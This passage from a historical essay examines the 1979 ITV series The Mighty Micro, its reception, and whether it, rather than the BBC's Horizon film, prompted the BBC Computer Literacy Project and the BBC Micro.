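The difference matters because the other guests' remedies address only the economic meaning, and no agreement about wages or hours would keep an ultra-intelligent machine under control. Sherman's mass unemployment could come from unintelligent, perfectly obedient machines, and a society could prevent it by sharing out work and income. Good's hour a week also raises the issue of how to share work, because it is only an average. Everyone could work for one hour, or one person in forty could work a full week while the rest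 had no work.

The time available might also differ. Stonier allowed thirty years for his transition, and Sherman's negotiations would have needed years. In 1959 Good had thought an artificial brain would probably be of little use until it was nearly big enough to set off the explosion, which would leave only a short interval between having no very good machines and having a great many. He valued early, limited experiments on ordinary computers partly because they would lengthen that interval and give people a chance to adapt.

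A viewer who knew Good's earlier work could have recognised all this in his remark about dispensable humans. Other viewers, hearing it alongside Sherman and Stonier, would probably have taken it as another comment on unemployment.

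## Reception and influence in Britain

### Reviews and audience figures

No review of the series from 1979 or 1980 has been found, nor has an audience figure. Reviews are most likely to be in the *Guardian*, the *Observer*, *New Scientist*, *The Listener* and *TV Times*, whose back issues have not yet been searched thoroughly. *The Times* could not have reviewed the first two programmes, because it did not return to print until 13 November, the day after the third was broadcast. ITV's ratings came from JICTAR, which the television companies ran jointly with advertisers, and its reports for that autumn should show how many people watched.

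The evidence found so far does not show whether the series was a hit or a flop. Low End Mac's *Acorn and the BBC Micro from Education to Obscurity*, an article about a computer maker, calls the series "very popular" but gives no figures. Jack Shafer reviewed the American edition of the book, so his review does not show what viewers thought of the series.

The only known press item from the time that mentions the series is a tribute to Evans by his friend Malcolm Peltu in the January 1980 issue of Personal Computer World. Peltu writes that the series "has to be shown posthumously" because of the ITV strike. His tense suggests that he wrote before the broadcasts began, so he probably could not report how they were received. His tribute is the best evidence that the strike postponed the series, although he wrongly names Thames Television as its maker.

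Peltu also reports that some scientists with a more academic approach criticised Evans for his populism and for taking on too many subjects. The criticism was of his career as a whole, and Peltu does not connect it with the television programmes. Peltu thought these scientists undervalued the work of explaining science to the public. His tribute lists machines that Evans's team had built at the National Physical Laboratory. One, called Mickie, questioned patients about their symptoms and could make some routine diagnoses, and it had already worked in a hospital. Another, Mavis, gave disabled people new ways to operate a computer. Evans therefore had practical experience behind at least some of his forecasts.

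### Later viewers' verdicts

Dunham is the only later writer who describes coming across Evans's forecasts when they were new. He had left a career in accountancy and was halfway through a psychology degree. If Evans was right, most existing jobs were at risk, so Dunham decided to find work that involved computers. He took further qualifications and, like Evans, combined computing with psychology. He credits the book and the series together, so it is impossible to tell how much the series contributed.

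Dunham disagrees with the many commentators who think Evans got more wrong than right. He attributes the failures partly to the limits of anyone's imagination in the 1970s. Evans did not foresee the internet, and he mentioned multimedia only as "colour graphics". Dunham also thinks Evans had too generous a view of human nature. Evans expected people to fill their extra leisure with art, science and philosophy, and Dunham wonders what he would have made of "fake news, selfies and cat videos". Replying to a reader who called Evans naive about psychology, Dunham pointed out that Evans was a psychologist.

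Dunham has another explanation for why the short working week never arrived. Large organisations now employ many people to administer things like quality and accountability, which they once considered inessential or could not afford. By making this administration possible, computers added to the total amount of work. A machine that halves the labour in a task will halve people's hours only if they aren't then asked to do more of it, as they often are with paperwork.

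D'Addario, who watched the series more than thirty years after its broadcast, was more enthusiastic. He called it excellent and wrote that the guests in the last programme talked as if they had just read the newspapers of 2013. He thought it prescient about home working, online shopping and education, and naive only about theft and war. He and Dunham seem to disagree about the internet, since D'Addario found many of its successes and perils predicted in the series. But Evans could foresee people shopping and working through a screen without foreseeing that they would also publish things to one another, including selfies and fake news.

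Dunham thought Evans had expected too much too soon from artificial intelligence. He wrote in 2017, and repeated in December 2023, that machines more intelligent than people "may still be as far away as ever". That was already doubtful by 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, which could answer questions and write essays on almost any subject. AI has improved a great deal since then, and his remark now looks much too pessimistic.

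Dunham is still right about the date, because Evans expected dramatic advances by 2000, give or take a decade or so, and ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. Evans gave no date for ultra-intelligent machines, so that forecast cannot be called late. According to Peltu's tribute, he believed such a machine would become "a beneficial intellectual helpmate to Man", a much more optimistic view than Good's warning about control.

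These verdicts are a poor guide to what the 1979 audience thought. People rarely write about an old documentary unless it impressed them, and D'Addario already knew which forecasts had come true when he watched the series.

### Questions in Parliament

Olewicz calls *The Mighty Micro* "arguably the most influential television programme ever shown in Britain". His reasons are that MPs asked questions in Parliament about the new technology and that the series led to the Computer Literacy Project, the BBC's 1980s campaign to teach the public to use computers.

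MPs had been asking such questions for well over a year before the series began. In *Computing for the Masses*, a chapter on the history of the BBC's project, Tilly Blyth (2012) quotes one from 25 May 1978 about microprocessors eliminating jobs over the next decade. That December, another MP asked for a progress report on a government study of the chip's effect on the economy. The minister mentioned in reply that the prime minister had brought in his central policy staff in June, according to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament.

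In April 1979, the MP Renée Short asked the government to run peak-time television advertisements about the jobs and economic prospects that microelectronics would produce (Hansard, 1979). The minister refused on the grounds that it was impractical to predict the effect on every firm. ITV began showing the six-part series The Mighty Micro less than seven months later.

The Commons debated information technology on 11 July 1980, after the series had aired. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1980), the opening speaker said that MPs often mentioned the subject but seldom had a chance to discuss it in detail. No reference to *The Mighty Micro* in Hansard has been found. The series may have encouraged some MPs to speak, but it did not make microchips a subject of parliamentary debate.

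### The *Horizon* film

The question of May 1978 came eight weeks after the BBC showed its *Horizon* film about the chip, "Now the Chips Are Down", on 31 March. According to Blyth, the film took more than two and a half years to research and produce. Its director, Edward Goldwyn, got his crew into a chip factory in California only because Robert Noyce of Intel overruled an earlier refusal. The film showed robots working without human help and suggested that automation would leave far fewer jobs in manufacturing. It ended with the charge that the government was "totally unaware" of what was coming. The screen then went blank, and a discussion followed about how to prevent mass unemployment.

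Blyth writes that the prime minister's office asked for a copy that night and that a trade union made 78 copies to show its members. Her source is an interview with Goldwyn, who had an obvious interest in making his film seem important. The BBC's history of the project mentions a rumour that the cabinet watched the film, which two of the project's leaders later stated as fact in an interview for the BBC (2018). The parliamentary question is firmer evidence, although the MP did not mention the film in it.

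Olewicz therefore credits *The Mighty Micro* with the same two effects that other accounts trace to *Horizon*. He may have conflated the two programmes, since they dealt with the same subject and appeared nineteen months apart.

### How the BBC's project began

The Computer Literacy Project came from the BBC's Continuing Education Television department, headed by Sheila Innes. According to Blyth, Innes asked two of her staff, Robert Albury and David Allen, to find out whether microelectronics deserved the department's attention. The Manpower Services Commission, a government body responsible for training, paid £10,000 for them to visit the United States, Japan and five European countries. The research led to three documentaries called *The Silicon Factor* and a report, *Microelectronics*, which went to every MP.

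The report argued for teaching computing at every level, from schoolchildren to professionals. Innes's department had combined a television series with local courses and other support in its adult literacy campaign of the 1970s. It decided to do the same for computers, so that viewers could learn to control the machines themselves.

The department wanted to teach BASIC, a programming language for beginners, but manufacturers used different versions. A program that ran on one computer might fail on another, so the BBC could not write a single course for everyone. It asked the manufacturers to adopt a common version, but they refused unless the BBC or the government paid for the chips they would need. The BBC then turned to Newbury Laboratories, a partly state-owned company, but by the end of 1980 Newbury had nothing that worked.

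The BBC finally wrote its own specification and invited seven British companies to bid. The leading contenders had less than a week to build a prototype. Engineers at Acorn, a small company in Cambridge, worked for three days and two nights and still could not get theirs to run. Then Hermann Hauser, a co-founder, suggested disconnecting it from the development equipment, and it started. The BBC's visitors arrived a few hours later, and Acorn won the contract.

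The machine became the BBC Micro. The first television series to use it, *The Computer Programme*, began on 11 January 1982, about four months late because Acorn had production problems. Acorn's contract required 12,000 machines, according to Low End Mac. Chris Garcia puts eventual sales at more than a million in *The BBC Micro* (2012), a history for the Computer History Museum in California. The BBC reports that over 85 per cent of primary schools and 65 per cent of secondary schools chose the BBC Micro under the government's scheme to put computers in schools.

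### Did *The Mighty Micro* lead to it?

Online histories often state that the BBC's project began "partly in response" to Evans's series. That claim rests on the Low End Mac article, which says the BBC became interested in microcomputers "after" the documentary. The article offers no evidence that the documentary caused this interest, and it wrongly names Evans as the producer. Garcia writes that the series "launched a greater interest in microcomputers" and that the BBC then began developing its own, but neither he nor Olewicz, who makes the same claim, gives a source. All three were writing decades later, and if they relied on the same sources, their agreement adds little support to the claim.

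Tilly Blyth's *The legacy of BBC Micro*, a report for the innovation charity Nesta, offers better evidence. Blyth worked in the BBC's written archives and interviewed people who had run the project. She names *The Mighty Micro* alongside the *Horizon* film when she explains how the BBC became aware of concerns about the chip's effect on jobs. This is a much smaller claim than Olewicz's, and she gives no reference for it. Her chapter of the same year tells much the same story and includes *Horizon*, but doesn't mention Evans.

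David Allen, one of the people who ran the project, also places the *Horizon* film at its beginnings in *The BBC Computer Literacy Project*, a lecture at the National Museum of Computing. In the 2018 interview, he and John Radcliffe, the executive producer, recalled that the film had caused much discussion in their department in 1978. The BBC's summaries of the lecture and the interview do not mention *The Mighty Micro*, and neither does its written history.

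BBC staff might remember their own film better than a rival's series, and they were recalling events from decades earlier. But Allen was one of the two people Innes sent abroad, so he ought to know what prompted the trip. A mention of Evans in a memo from late 1979 would be stronger evidence than these recollections, as would one in *Towards Computer Literacy* (1983), BBC Education's booklet about the project, which was written much closer to the events.

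The dates at first seem to favour the series:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March 1978 | *Horizon* shows "Now the Chips Are Down" |
| 1979 | The BBC consults government departments about a major project |
| 29 October to 3 December 1979 | ITV shows *The Mighty Micro* |
| Early 1980 | Innes sends Allen and Albury to investigate, according to Blyth |
| 19 March 1980 | The BBC shows the first part of *The Silicon Factor* |
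| August 1980 | The BBC distributes *Microelectronics*, according to Blyth |
| 11 January 1982 | *The Computer Programme* begins |

Allen and Albury probably started work in 1979. The BBC's *Computer Literacy Project Timeline* gives 19 March 1980 as the first broadcast of *The Silicon Factor*. If Innes acted in early 1980, within weeks of Evans's last programme, they would have had at most eleven weeks to visit seven countries and get the first documentary on air. A 1979 start would also fit the consultations that Allen and Radcliffe remembered from that year, and some references date the *Microelectronics* report itself to 1979.

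If the research began before 29 October, the series cannot have prompted it. Evans might still have influenced it through his book or his BBC radio work, but nobody involved is known to have mentioned this.

Even if Blyth's date is right, the series could explain only why the BBC looked into microelectronics, not why it chose to teach programming or commission a computer. The BBC chose to teach programming because of Allen and Albury's research and the adult literacy campaign, and it commissioned a computer because the existing versions of BASIC were incompatible. Garcia himself notes that the BBC's programmes had a different emphasis from Evans's.

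The BBC was also under other pressures. *Microelectronics in education* (2011), an article in a journal for science teachers, credits a 1978 address to the nation by the prime minister, James Callaghan, with leading to early initiatives by the BBC and two government departments. The *Horizon* film, government encouragement and public money were already in place, so the BBC would probably have gone ahead even if ITV had never shown *The Mighty Micro*.

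### Public interest

The series may still have helped create an audience for the BBC's project. Johnston wrote in a June 1980 newspaper column, included in *Who's Afraid Of The Micro Chip* (1981), that politicians, journalists and the public had become aware "quite suddenly" of microelectronics. Six programmes on a national network presumably contributed, but so did two years of political argument and press coverage. Without audience figures, there is no way to estimate how much of this awareness was due to Evans.

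Dunham's change of career shows that Evans's ideas could have a large effect on one person, but evidence that they did so for many people is harder to find. In 2012, 292 people who had been interested in computing in the 1980s completed an online survey by Blyth. The respondents she quotes mention *Star Trek*, *Blake's 7*, arcade games, the BBC's own programmes and parents who brought computers home, but not *The Mighty Micro*. This is only weak evidence that the series mattered less, because she quotes a small selection of answers, her survey was about the BBC's project, and several of the people quoted were young children in 1979.

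ITV did not consider a computer of its own until late 1983, when the BBC Micro was already a success. The proposed machine would have cost £399, the same as the BBC's more powerful model. The ITV companies voted against it because it might have broken the rules on sponsorship and put them in competition with computer makers that bought advertising from them.
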